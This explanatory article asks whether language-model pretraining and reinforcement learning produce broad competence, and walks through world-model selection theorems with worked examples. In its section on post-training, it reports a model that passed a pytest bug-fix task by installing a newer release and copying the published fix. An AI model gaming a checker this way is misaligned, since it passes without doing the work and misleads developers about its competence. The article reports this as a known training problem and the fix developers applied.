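# Do language-model pretraining and reinforcement learning produce competence across many goals?

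## The question and the training methods it concerns

In research on artificial agents, a world model is an approximation of how an environment's state changes under each action an agent could take. Since 2024, researchers have proved several theorems showing that an agent must have learned such a model if it can achieve many different goals or keeps performing well after its environment changes. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, now work as agents on a wide range of tasks. Whether the theorems apply to them depends on how much competence their training produces and over how many goals, which researchers disagree about.

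A single agent built on one such model can now do things like repair faulty software, book a trip through a web browser, and play a game that comes without instructions. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it released in 2026, reports record results on computer and browser use. It also reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out both the rules and the aim. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra also wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand, and used them to track the state of the game and plan.

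That looks like a world model, but not every language model can do it. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running table of scores, lists Inkling 2 Small, a model from November 2026, at 96.5% on the organisation's oldest benchmark and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. It is also hard to know how new the games are to the models that do well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this problem about Claude Opus 5. Anthropic developed that model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, and its gains on a private set of puzzle games were narrower. The same could be true of any model newer than the benchmark, including Astra.

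The theorems concern success across a whole set of goals or environments, so they don't cover a set of rules worked out on the spot for one game. They also don't depend on how an agent was trained. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves its result for any agent that succeeds often enough, however it came to do so. Using these theorems to argue that a trained language model has a world model therefore requires first showing that training made it competent across such a set. The theorems don't establish that step, and it is the one in dispute.

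### How developers train a language model

Published training recipes are now broadly alike. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from the chip maker NVIDIA, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, each describe one in detail.

Pretraining comes first. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. What counts is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. Suppose the text runs "she dropped the glass and it" and the next word is "shattered". A network that gave "shattered" a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.7, while one that gave it 0.01 incurs a loss of 4.6. The training procedure then nudges the network's internal settings so as to make the loss smaller. Over a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the total is

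$$-\sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

NVIDIA used 20 trillion tokens for pretraining, choosing the first 15 trillion mainly for variety and the last 5 trillion mainly for quality. Xiaomi used 30 trillion for the larger of its two models and 48 trillion for the smaller, including images and sound. The network's predictions don't affect what it receives next, because the passage already exists.

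The corpus can include machine-generated text as well as human writing. NVIDIA mixes in machine-written questions and answers. Xiaomi follows pretraining with a "mid-training" phase whose data include records of software agents working on coding, office and research tasks. Any claim about what a model can learn from predicting text therefore depends on what text it is trained on.

A network that has only been pretrained continues text, and the most likely continuation of a question may be another question. To make it answer instead, instruction tuning (which engineers usually call "supervised fine-tuning") trains the network further on requests paired with good responses, such as "Name the capital of Australia in one word" paired with "Canberra". The loss is the same as in pretraining, but typically only the response tokens count towards it.

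Many of these examples are now long records of work on a task. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA assembled about 370,000 conversations in which another model typed commands into a live computer terminal, read the output and continued. It also collected other models' attempts to fix real software bugs, and discarded those that showed bad habits, such as editing code without running the tests. The model in training learns to reproduce the remaining records. It doesn't act at this stage, so the training doesn't test whether its own choices would work.

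In reinforcement-learning post-training, the model acts. For example, NVIDIA trained a model to repair software by giving it a code repository and letting it issue commands for up to 200 turns. The model then submitted a patch, and a checking program ran tests that the model had not seen. The reward depended on whether the patch passed or failed. This model was one of more than ten specialists whose skills NVIDIA later merged into the final model.

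To turn passes and fails into changes to the model, the developers have it attempt the same task several times and compare the attempts. Xiaomi's developers draw 1,568 tasks at each training step and let the model try each one 16 times, which makes about 25,000 attempts. If 4 of the 16 attempts at a task pass, and a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the average score is 0.25. Each attempt's "advantage" is its score minus that average, which is +0.75 for a pass and −0.25 for a fail (the usual algorithm then rescales these numbers). The update makes the tokens in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. The model learns only from tasks that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails, because if all 16 attempts have the same result, every advantage is zero. Xiaomi's developers filter those groups out.

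Leaving out some corrections, the quantity that training makes smaller is

$$-\sum_{i} A \,\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

where $A$ is the advantage of the attempt. This is very nearly the pretraining formula. The difference is that the tokens are now the model's own, and that the weight on them depends on what happened after the model produced them.

Besides software, NVIDIA's list includes web search, office work, mathematics, science, safety and conversation. For office tasks, Xiaomi's developers build mock workplaces, with files, databases and imitation software, that they can reset after every attempt, and they grade the result against a checklist of yes-or-no items. For a trip-booking task built the same way, a program could check that the mock airline's database lists the right passenger on the right flight and that nothing else in it has changed.

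The score measures what the checker tests, which is not always what the developers intended. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a model that was asked to fix a bug in pytest, a program for testing other programs. The model installed a newer release of pytest and read the published fix there. A model that copies such a fix can pass the tests without showing that it could have found the bug itself. Xiaomi's developers have since blocked many of these shortcuts and cancel the reward when they confirm that a model has used one, but a training score remains an imperfect guide to competence.

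### Terms

In the theorems, an environment has states, and each action moves it from one state to another with some probability. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines it as a mapping from the history and the task to probabilities over the next action. A policy that takes a stated goal as an input, as this one does, is called goal-conditioned. A language-model agent fits this description fairly naturally. The history is the conversation so far, including any output from the terminal or browser, the goal is the user's request, and the action is the next command or reply.

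Richens and colleagues define a goal as a set of desired states or actions plus a time by which the agent must reach them (now, at the next step, or eventually). Goals can combine in sequence or as alternatives. In their example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or go and alert an engineer. The goal depth, written *n*, is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in sequence.

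Regret is how far an agent's success falls short of the best achievable on the same task. If the best possible policy would fix the machine (or find the engineer) with probability 0.8 and the robot manages 0.6, its regret is 0.2. Dividing that by the best achievable probability, 0.8, gives a failure rate δ of 0.25. A δ of 0 means that the agent is optimal, while every agent meets a guarantee of δ = 1. An agent that wins a nearly hopeless game one time in twenty has no regret if no policy could do better. A limit on regret can hold for every goal in a set, which is worst-case competence, or only on average over a distribution of goals, which is average-case competence.

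A world model here is a table of approximate transition probabilities, or anything that contains the same information. It gives the approximate probability of each next state for a given state and action. For the software agent, one entry might be that deleting a certain configuration file makes the program crash on its next start. This definition is narrower than many in the literature. Zhu's includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with prediction or decisions. Other researchers say a network has a world model when they find that it encodes the current position of a board game, but that position is a state and does not by itself include what a move would do.

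Distribution shift is a change in the process that generates the situations an agent encounters. For example, if the airline's site starts reading 03/04 as 3 April instead of 4 March, the booking agent's environment has shifted, and an agent that keeps entering dates the old way will book the wrong day. If the user instead asks for a train rather than a plane, the agent has a new goal in the same environment.

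### Selection theorems and the good regulator

A selection theorem shows that whatever performs well enough under given conditions must have a certain internal structure. Selection here includes more than natural selection. *Understanding Selection Theorems* gives the examples of a researcher who scraps some agent designs and keeps others, and of a market in which bad traders go bankrupt. Training a network also counts, since it keeps adjustments that lower the loss or raise the reward. As Nayebi (2026) makes explicit in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, no selection theorem can show that an agent must draw distinctions that its goals never test.

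The modern results descend from the good regulator theorem. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that responds to a system to keep some outcome steady. The main example in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* is a thermostat, where the system is the fluctuating temperature outside and the outcome is the temperature of the room. Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcome, roughly how scattered the outcomes are, and the best regulator minimizes it. Suppose that in some state of the system a regulator picks at random between two actions with different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the action whose outcome is already more common would make the outcomes less scattered, so this regulator is not the best. Any randomness left in the best regulator's choice therefore makes no difference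 to the outcome, and removing it makes the action a fixed function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system, and concluded as a corollary that a living brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently for survival, must form models of its environment.

The weakness is that a function can return the same value for every input, so a policy that takes the same action in every state satisfies the theorem, as Richens and colleagues point out. For example, a regulator that always keeps a pipe's valve shut holds the downstream flow (the outcome) at zero, whatever the upstream pressure (the system). Because the outcome never varies, this is a best regulator and counts as a "model" of the pressure, though it contains no information about it. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a device that merely copies the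 system's state to its output would also count, and that the 1970 proof assumes the regulator has the system's full state from the start. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the definition is so permissive that the theorem gives no evidence that agents need internal models. These objections are right about the 1970 result, whose conclusion is far weaker than its title.

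The problem can be fixed by requiring more of the agent. In Wentworth's version, the regulator must store what it has observed before it finds out which of many possible "games" it will have to play. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) sorts the later theorems into those that require low regret across a family of changes to the environment and those that require it across a rich family of multi-step goals in a fixed environment. In every version, the variety of the demands rules out the trivial policy of keeping the valve shut, which fails once someone asks for water. Whether these results apply to language models therefore depends largely on whether their training makes similarly varied demands.

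### Four views

Some people think text prediction is enough to produce competence across many goals, because the text describes people pursuing nearly every goal, and an instruction only has to pick one out. Others think it cannot be enough, because a network that predicts text has no goals of its own to succeed or fail at. A more recent position is that pretraining does leave something missing, and that reinforcement learning on many tasks supplies it. Still others doubt that any collection of training tasks is enough, because they think broad competence develops only under something like the pressure to survive, where a system that fails stops existing or leaves no copies.

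## What the theorems require of an agent

Applying the theorems to a language model requires a precise definition of "competence." The two main theorems define it differently, one in terms of many goals and the other in terms of changing conditions.

### Many goals in an unchanging environment

Richens and colleagues assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and these probabilities stay the same over time. The agent sees the full state at every step. It can also get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions, so none of its mistakes are permanent. A robot vacuum cleaner in a small flat comes fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but a software agent that can delete the only copy of a file or send an email does not, because it can't undo those actions.

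A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals it contains, not the number of steps needed to achieve them. "Eventually reach the charger" has depth 1 even if getting there takes a thousand steps.

The agent is a goal-conditioned policy that chooses its actions without randomness. Its failure rate must be at most δ on every goal up to depth n, but it can fail completely on deeper goals. Richens and colleagues don't require the agent to plan, to have consistent preferences or to have any particular architecture.

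From these assumptions they prove that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities, to within a known error.

### How choices reveal a probability

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the maintenance robot is in front of a stopped machine, and each press of a button starts the machine with some probability P. An outsider who wants to infer P from the robot's choices gives it a goal it can meet in two ways. The robot must either ring a bell or flash a lamp, and then press the button ten times. If it rang the bell, it succeeds if the machine starts at most k times, and if it flashed the lamp, it succeeds if the machine starts more than k times.

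After each success the robot has to stop the machine again before the next press, and there is no time limit. The robot can't affect how often a press works, so the only decision that matters is the one it makes at the start, between the bell and the lamp. If P is 0.3, the chances over ten presses are these:

| k | At most k starts (bell) | More than k starts (lamp) | Choice of a perfect robot | Choice of a robot with δ = 0.5 |
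|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | lamp | lamp |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | lamp | lamp |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | lamp | either |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | bell | either |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | bell | bell |

The outsider sets the goal with k = 0, then k = 1, and so on, and notes the first k at which the robot rings the bell. For a perfect robot, this k is 3, which gives an estimate of 3 out of 10, or 0.3. The estimate isn't always exact, because this k is the median number of starts, which can differ from the average by up to one. The estimate can therefore be off by up to 0.1 with ten presses and 0.01 with a hundred.

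A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 can make the worse bet and still meet its guarantee, as long as that bet is at least half as likely to win as the better one. At k = 1 it has to flash the lamp, because 0.15 is less than half of 0.85. At k = 2 and k = 3 it can do either, and at k = 4 it has to ring the bell. It therefore first rings the bell at k = 2, 3 or 4, and the outsider's estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

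The outsider doesn't need to watch any presses, because the robot's first action shows which outcome it expects. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives the full table of transition probabilities. That table is a world model in the sense used here, and anyone who can give the agent goals can work it out.

### How accurate the model has to be

Each press adds two sub-goals (get to the stopped machine and press, then obtain the right result), and the bell or lamp adds one more. Ten presses therefore make a goal of depth 21. In terms of depth, the error that Richens and colleagues prove is

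$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the estimate and $P$ the true probability. The formula comes from a standard limit on how much probability can lie far from an average (the one-sided Chebyshev inequality). It is a little cautious. For the robot with δ = 0.5 it allows an error of about 0.2 at depth 21, though the table shows that the error can't exceed 0.1.

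For a transition that happens half the time (P = 0.5) and an agent with δ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1/√(n − 1). At n = 2 the bound is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The error is at most 0.14 at n = 51 (25 presses) and at most 0.07 at n = 201 (100 presses). Halving this bound takes about four times the depth.

Greater depth can make up for a very high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 needs only a tenth of the best achievable chance of success, but if it manages that on every goal up to depth 501, the error at P = 0.5 is at most 0.1. On long goals, an agent with a larger error would miss even this low standard. When P = 0.5, the chance of more than 150 starts in 250 presses is below one in a thousand, so an agent that bets on it falls far short of a tenth of the best achievable chance.

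An agent's error on a rare event can be larger than the event's probability. If a transition has a probability of 0.01, an agent with δ = 0.5 and n = 201 can be wrong by 0.014, so it can treat the transition as impossible. For a software agent, such a transition might be a payment going through twice or a disk filling up halfway through an update.

The formula also guarantees very little at the depth of most everyday requests. "Book the flight, then the hotel, then send me the itinerary" has three sub-goals. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, competence at every goal of depth 3 guarantees only that the error is at most 0.71, which is close to useless. The agent's actual model could be far better, but evidence for that would have to come from somewhere other than this theorem.

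### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

At n = 1 the formula divides by zero, so it gives no limit. To check whether this was only a weakness of the proof, Richens and colleagues prove a separate theorem about "myopic" agents, whose goals all have the form "be in one of these states at the next step". They show that even an optimal myopic agent doesn't need a world model.

To act optimally, a myopic agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach the target states, but not how likely it is to do so. If the button and a lever are equally likely to start the machine, a robot that always presses the button is optimal whether that probability is 0.01 or 0.99, so we can't infer the probability from its choices. The general proof uses the same idea. Any choices a myopic agent makes are optimal in an environment where all actions have identical effects, and the transition probability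 in such an environment can take any value from 0 to 1.

Neither theorem covers an agent that is good at bringing about single, distant outcomes. The main theorem gives no limit at depth 1, and the theorem on myopic agents covers only the next step. This gap matters for language models because much of the reinforcement learning described above checks for one outcome at the end of a long attempt. For example, "make the tests pass" is a single sub-goal to be achieved eventually, so it has depth 1 even if the repair takes 200 turns. One could break the repair down into a sequence (find the bug, write a patch, run the tests), but the checker doesn't usually score those parts separately, and a high overall pass rate doesn't show that the agent could carry out other sequences of the same length.

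### The goals that the proof uses

The theorem, as Richens and colleagues state it, assumes competence at every goal up to depth n. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, calculates that the number of these goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

The proof needs far fewer goals. The outsider finds one transition probability by setting one either-or goal for each value of k. According to Nayebi, finding all of them takes a number of goals proportional to the number of presses, times the number of actions, times the square of the number of states. With 20 states, 5 actions and 25 presses, that is about 50,000 goals. The outsider could reconstruct the environment from the agent's choices on these goals even if the agent were incompetent at everything else.

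This makes the assumption weaker in one way, but the goals are very odd. Nobody asks an assistant to restart a server either at most twelve times or more than twelve times in 25 tries, and to announce in advance which it will be. The goals also take almost no skill to carry out. Cifuentes points out that after the opening choice, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random. There is no deadline, so it will eventually reach the right state, and its actions don't change the odds of each try. These goals test only whether the agent can tell which of two outcomes is more likely.

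An agent might therefore do well at everything its users request and still lack the competence that the proof uses, because it bets badly on the number of successful restarts. It might also bet well but be too clumsy to finish a real task. Richens and colleagues think other sets of tasks would probably also suffice, and they suggest that future work look for simple "universal" sets. Until someone finds a sufficient set that resembles ordinary work, success at ordinary work doesn't meet the theorem's assumption, though it might still be good evidence that an agent would meet it.

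Researchers have since relaxed several of the other assumptions. Cifuentes and Nayebi both allow the agent to make random choices and to see only part of the state. Nayebi also replaces the guarantee on every goal with one that holds on average, as Richens and colleagues do in their own experiment.

The theorem shows that the policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent consults that information when it plans. A gigantic list of the right action for every history and goal would also satisfy the theorem, since the outsider could put the same bets to the list. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the existence of a world model and not any particular use of it.

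### One objective under changing conditions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, keep the objective fixed and change the environment instead. They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which is a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and the probability of each variable's values given the values of its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is.

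In this setting, a distribution shift is an intervention that changes a variable from outside. Richens and Everitt use "local" interventions, in which the variable's new value depends only on its old one. Examples include fixing a variable at some value, adding a constant to it, and swapping true for false. They also allow mixtures, in which one intervention happens with some probability and another happens otherwise, such as adding random noise to a measurement.

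The agent must have low regret under all local interventions and all their mixtures, where regret is the absolute shortfall from the best achievable expected utility. The agent is told which intervention has taken place but cannot retrain. If its regret is always zero, its decisions determine the whole causal network upstream of the utility, both the arrows and the probabilities. If its regret is small, they determine an approximation, which may omit weak causal links. The error grows in proportion to the regret.

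One example is a doctor who sorts patients by risk, using their symptoms and medical history. The doctor moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that may cure some diseases and cause some side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the new patients by making random decisions. To do well on this ward and every other ward with its own treatment, the doctor has to know how each treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases and symptoms cause one another. A medical AI that could do the same would need a causal model of similar accuracy.

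Like the proof with the bell and the lamp, this one works by finding the point where a decision flips. In an example with invented numbers, some patients have an infection and some have an ulcer, and the doctor can't see either directly. Labelling a patient "high risk" gains 4 points if the patient has an ulcer and loses 1 point otherwise, so the label is worth using when the chance of an ulcer is above 0.2. On one ward, a drug has cleared the infection in everybody, and the doctor labels a typical patient "low risk".

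An outsider who knows the points now asks what the doctor would do if the same drug also had a side effect, giving an ulcer to a share r of the patients. The doctor's label flips when r reaches 1/15. At the flip, the overall chance of an ulcer must be exactly 0.2. If p is the chance of an ulcer in a patient who has no infection and escapes the side effect, then

$$r + (1 - r)\,p = 0.2,$$

and with r = 1/15 this gives p = 1/7, or about 0.14. The outsider has learned how common ulcers are once the infection is gone, though the doctor never stated it. The same method on a ward where everybody has the infection gives the chance of an ulcer with it. If the two chances differ, the infection is a cause of ulcers.

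An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition for extending this to a whole network. To keep utility high when things change, an agent must account for how the direct causes of utility affect it, then how the causes of those causes affect them, and so on upstream. The formal proof follows the same order, starting from the variables that directly affect utility and working backwards, holding the rest fixed at each step.

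Richens and Everitt make three further assumptions. First, the best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, which rules out cases like the valve, where one fixed choice is always best. Second, the environment must not be so finely balanced that a variable's influence leaves the best decision unchanged, as when a variable affects the spread of results but not their average. Such cases are vanishingly rare if the probabilities in the network are drawn at random. Third, the agent's decision must not alter the part of the environment that the utility depends on. The doctor's label meets this condition because it doesn't affect whether the patient has an ulcer, but most of a software agent's actions would not. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions do affect their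 environment.

The theorem assumes that the agent is told what has changed, and this strengthens the conclusion. An agent that copes with unannounced changes could cope with announced ones by ignoring the announcement, so any knowledge that announced changes require is also necessary for the harder task. The theorem does require presenting the agent with different changes and comparing its decisions. As *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* points out, both theorems treat the agent as a function that takes a known task or known conditions as input, and they extract the model by varying that input.

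### Why new conditions demand more than new goals

An agent that can handle every change must know more about its environment than an agent that can handle every goal. Richens and colleagues show this with an environment whose state has two parts, one of which causes the other within the same step. Say the two parts are a server and its status light. When the agent restarts the server, nine times out of ten the server ends up running with a green light, and one time in ten it ends up down with a red light. The agent needs only those figures for any goal that involves the server and the light. It can plan a restart, expect a 10% failure rate and try again if the light is red.

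The figures would look the same whether the server drives the light, as it normally would, or the light drives the server, say because a safety relay cuts the power whenever the lamp circuit is dead. Now an engineer wires the light so that it is always green. One restart in ten will still leave the server down if the server drives the light, but every restart will work if the light drives the server. To act well after this change, an agent has to know which part drives the other, but it could have mastered every goal in the original environment without finding out.

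Richens and Everitt show that if an agent makes good decisions for a single objective under every local change to its environment, those decisions determine what any intervention would do. They therefore also determine the best policy for any other objective in the same environment. For example, a trip-booking agent that keeps booking the right day however the booking site changes gives more evidence of what it knows about the site than one that can book trains as well as planes.

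Nayebi shows that even the exact transition probabilities don't, in general, determine what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently. For example, if the robot presses the button and the machine stays off, we can't tell from the probabilities whether pulling the lever instead would have started it.

### From competence to a model, and not the reverse

In both theorems, competence implies a model, but neither theorem can show that a training method produces the competence. A sceptic can still use them to rule competence out. If a language model's behaviour in some environment can't yield an accurate transition model, the language model can't be competent across all the relevant goals there. Richens and colleagues similarly conclude that in environments nobody can model well, no agent can be guaranteed to succeed at long tasks, and agents will have to learn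 as they go.

The theorems allow for an agent that has a model of its environment but lacks broad competence. Such an agent might know exactly how its environment works but plan badly or misread the request. Richens and colleagues accept that their method can underestimate this agent's knowledge, and that looking inside the network may reveal a model their method misses. Poor results on long tasks are therefore weaker evidence of ignorance than they seem.

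Supporters of broad training often add that if low regret across many tasks is impossible without a world model, then training that rewards low regret across many tasks should push a network to learn one. The network could then use that model on tasks it never trained on. Both papers suggest this when discussing how general abilities could emerge from narrow training objectives. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the incentive doesn't help if the network can't learn a world model from its training data.

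Richens and Everitt themselves caution that a simple reward signal may not be enough, because an agent can't learn the correct causal model, and so can't generalise, if more than one model fits its training data.

The doctor's case shows how data can fail to do this. Imagine records of 100 patients, of whom 20 had both the infection and an ulcer, 10 had only the infection, 10 had only an ulcer and 60 had neither. Leaving other causes aside, the infection may cause ulcers, or an ulcer may let the infection in. On the new ward, the drug has cleared the infection. If the infection causes ulcers, the ulcer rate there should match the rate among uninfected patients in the records, which is 10 out of 70, or 0.14. If ulcers let the infection in, the rate should stay at 30 out of 100, or 0.3. The doctor should label a typical patient "low risk" in the first case and "high risk" in the second.

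A million more records of the same kind wouldn't help the doctor, and neither would a stronger incentive to label patients correctly on the old ward, because both explanations fit equally well there. The doctor would need different evidence, such as results from a ward where somebody had intervened, or prior knowledge that ruled out one explanation. Richens and Everitt leave open whether current training methods supply enough such evidence.

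### What someone would have to show

To apply either theorem to a trained language model, someone would have to show that the model meets these conditions, or comes close enough for a weaker version of the theorem to apply:

1. The language model works as an agent. Its outputs are actions that succeed or fail, and its choices respond to the goal or to the conditions that it is told about.
2. Its goals go beyond the next step and consist of many sub-goals in order. At P = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, it takes about 50 of them to bring the possible error down to 0.14.
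3. The goals it can achieve are varied enough to test the transitions in question, as the either-or goals do. A long list of tasks that all depend on the same few facts about the environment wouldn't be enough.
4. Its failure rate stays below 1 on every goal in the set. A high average score can hide goals on which it always fails, and a single such goal breaks the original guarantee.
5. For the causal result, it keeps its regret low when someone changes the variables that matter, with no retraining and under all local changes, including ones that its developers didn't think of.
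6. Its training data, or its own experience of acting, contain enough information to tell the true model from others that fit equally well.
7. The environment is close enough to the one in the theorem. The live web changes from week to week, shows an agent only part of its state and doesn't always let it undo what it has done.

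## The case that predicting text and following instructions already cover many goals

To meet those conditions, a language model must respond to a wide variety of goals. On the most optimistic view of pretraining, it can learn to do so from ordinary text. People usually write for a reason, and much of what they write records someone trying to get something done. A forum thread about a boiler that keeps cutting out contains a goal (a warm house), a series of actions, the result of each one and often a fix. To predict the next message well, a network has to learn what the owner wants, what they have already ruled out and what happens when someone bleeds a radiator. A corpus of trillions of tokens includes threads like this about almost everything people try to do, so a user who wants help with one of those things only has to write the start of a relevant thread.

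Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, makes this argument more precise. An author forms an intention from beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be, then writes something to carry it out. The training data contains only the writing, but the same beliefs and desires shape the whole document, so a network that infers them from the opening will predict the rest better.

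Andreas tried this on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of facts, a third believed another, and a third believed both, even where they contradicted each other. Each article had a single author, whose kind was not labeled. After training on 10,000 articles, a small network wrote new ones, about a third of which matched each kind of author. By around the fifth word of an article, a simple readout of the network's internal state identified the kind of author 98% of the time. When Andreas set that state to the average for the first kind, the network wrote that kind's statements 89% of the time.

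These authors only listed facts, so the experiment shows a network inferring beliefs but gives little evidence about goals. The closest real example Andreas gives is a network that other researchers had trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its units indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and the researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by fixing that unit at an extreme value.

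Andreas doesn't think the network as a whole is an agent, since it has no consistent beliefs from one sample to the next. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, objects that such a system has no goal of its own. The optimists reply that it doesn't need its own goal if a prompt can make it act like someone who has one.

### From web pages to instructions

The idea that a prompt can name a task goes back at least to *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2. A system that does one task has to estimate p(output | input), but a general system also has to take the task into account and estimate p(output | input, task). The task can be written as words in the same sequence, such as "translate to French" followed by an English sentence and then a French one. The web already contains such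 sequences. One page in GPT-2's training set quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and finds it "somewhat better in French: 'parfum.'"

Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough network would learn to infer and perform such tasks because doing so improves its predictions. They trained GPT-2 on about 8 million web pages and then asked it questions about passages they gave it. Without using the test's 127,000 training examples, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100, which matched or beat three of four comparison systems.

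They also argued that this should work. Pretraining counts the loss on every token, so a network that predicts every token as well as possible also predicts the answers as well as possible, and training on the task with the same sequences would add nothing. In practice, Radford and colleagues found that networks learned much more slowly this way. The argument also defines success as giving the answer that the text gives, even when the text is wrong.

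OpenAI's *Language models are few-shot learners* (2020) reported that larger models were much better at picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. They did worse when the prompt contained only a request. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues suspected this was because requests without examples didn't look enough like the pretraining text. They took a model with 137 billion parameters (adjustable internal settings) and trained it further on 62 datasets, rewritten as instructions and grouped into 12 clusters by type of task. To test the model on one type of task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, they left that whole cluster out of this further training.

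The resulting model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had examples in the prompt. Scores on the held-out task types generally rose as Wei and colleagues added more clusters of tasks to the training, and the scores hadn't levelled off at seven clusters. Training only on inputs and outputs, without instructions, gave much worse results, so the gain came partly from learning to follow instructions. But FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of seven tasks that amounted to finishing a sentence, and instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at held-out tasks.

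Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, ran a similar test, holding out four types of task from training. Their 11-billion-parameter model, T0, matched or beat a GPT-3 model about 16 times its size on 9 of 11 datasets. T0 also beat its untuned version on all the held-out tasks, so the model size below which instruction tuning hurts performance must depend on the kind of model. Training on more wordings of each task made T0 less sensitive to how a request was phrased.

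Webson and colleagues questioned how much of the earlier success was generalisation. Many websites are lists of trivia questions with answers, the same data one would collect to train a question-answering system, so a pretrained model that answers trivia may have had direct training in the task. This supports the view that text covers most goals, but it makes it harder to predict how a model would handle a goal that nobody has written about.

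The FLAN and T0 experiments are good evidence that instruction tuning carries over to new types of request. But nearly all the requests call for a single reply, often a choice from a short list. They resemble "myopic" goals, and Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal agent needs no world model for those. The experiments therefore showed competence at many types of request, but not at tasks that take many steps. Instruction tuning in 2026 does include such tasks, through long records of terminal work and software repair.

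Zhu gives a current version of the argument. Consider a log in which a user states a goal, someone types a command and the computer prints a result. A network that predicts the command is learning a policy, and when it predicts the result it is learning what actions do. Other text gives the result first and then explains how somebody got it, and predicting that explanation means inferring an action from its outcome. The same loss trains all of these. For an action a and a result o, given the history h and the goal g,

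$$p(a, o \mid h, g) = p(a \mid h, g)\,p(o \mid h, a, g) = p(o \mid h, g)\,p(a \mid h, o, g).$$

### Modelling the text and achieving the goal

The argument so far combines two claims that need different support. The first is that a good predictor is a model of what it predicts, which is true by construction and doesn't need a selection theorem. A network that gives accurate probabilities for the next token is a model of the text, and where the text records actions and their results, it is also a model of how those actions turned out for the people who took them. The second claim is about how well the network models situations that the text doesn't cover, and it has to be tested by experiment.

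The other claim is that the network is competent at the goals people give it. Neither the theorems nor a low loss can establish this, because a network could have accurate knowledge and not use it to achieve a goal, just as a person could know exactly how often each chess opening wins and still play a popular one that wins less often.

The training objective doesn't rule out competence, either. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that "next-token predictor" describes an AI at only one level, and that a human brain is a predictor of sense data at that same level. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the label rules out competence, but it doesn't show what a particular predictor does when given a goal.

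Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove something close to the first claim for whole passages. When a network trained to the lowest loss continues a real document from some point, no checking program up to a chosen size can tell the network's next k tokens from the document's own, except by a small margin. In this sense, training on one token at a time also keeps longer passages coherent. The network's size must grow with k and the checker's size, but only polynomially, and it doesn't depend on the document's length.

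The proof shows that any checker that can tell a network's text from real text can be used to improve the network. Suppose a checker examines ten tokens at a time for brackets that never close, and flags the network's text 10 percentage points more often than real text. Someone could build a slightly larger network that contains the checker and makes the flagged continuations less likely. Cao and Vempala show that if the checker's margin is α and it reads k tokens at a time, this lowers the loss by at least α²/4k per token, which is 0.00025 here. The loss can't fall below zero, so only a limited number of these improvements are possible. At most sizes, therefore, if a network has the lowest possible loss for its size, no such checker can tell its text from real text by that margin, even if the developers don't know what the checkers are.

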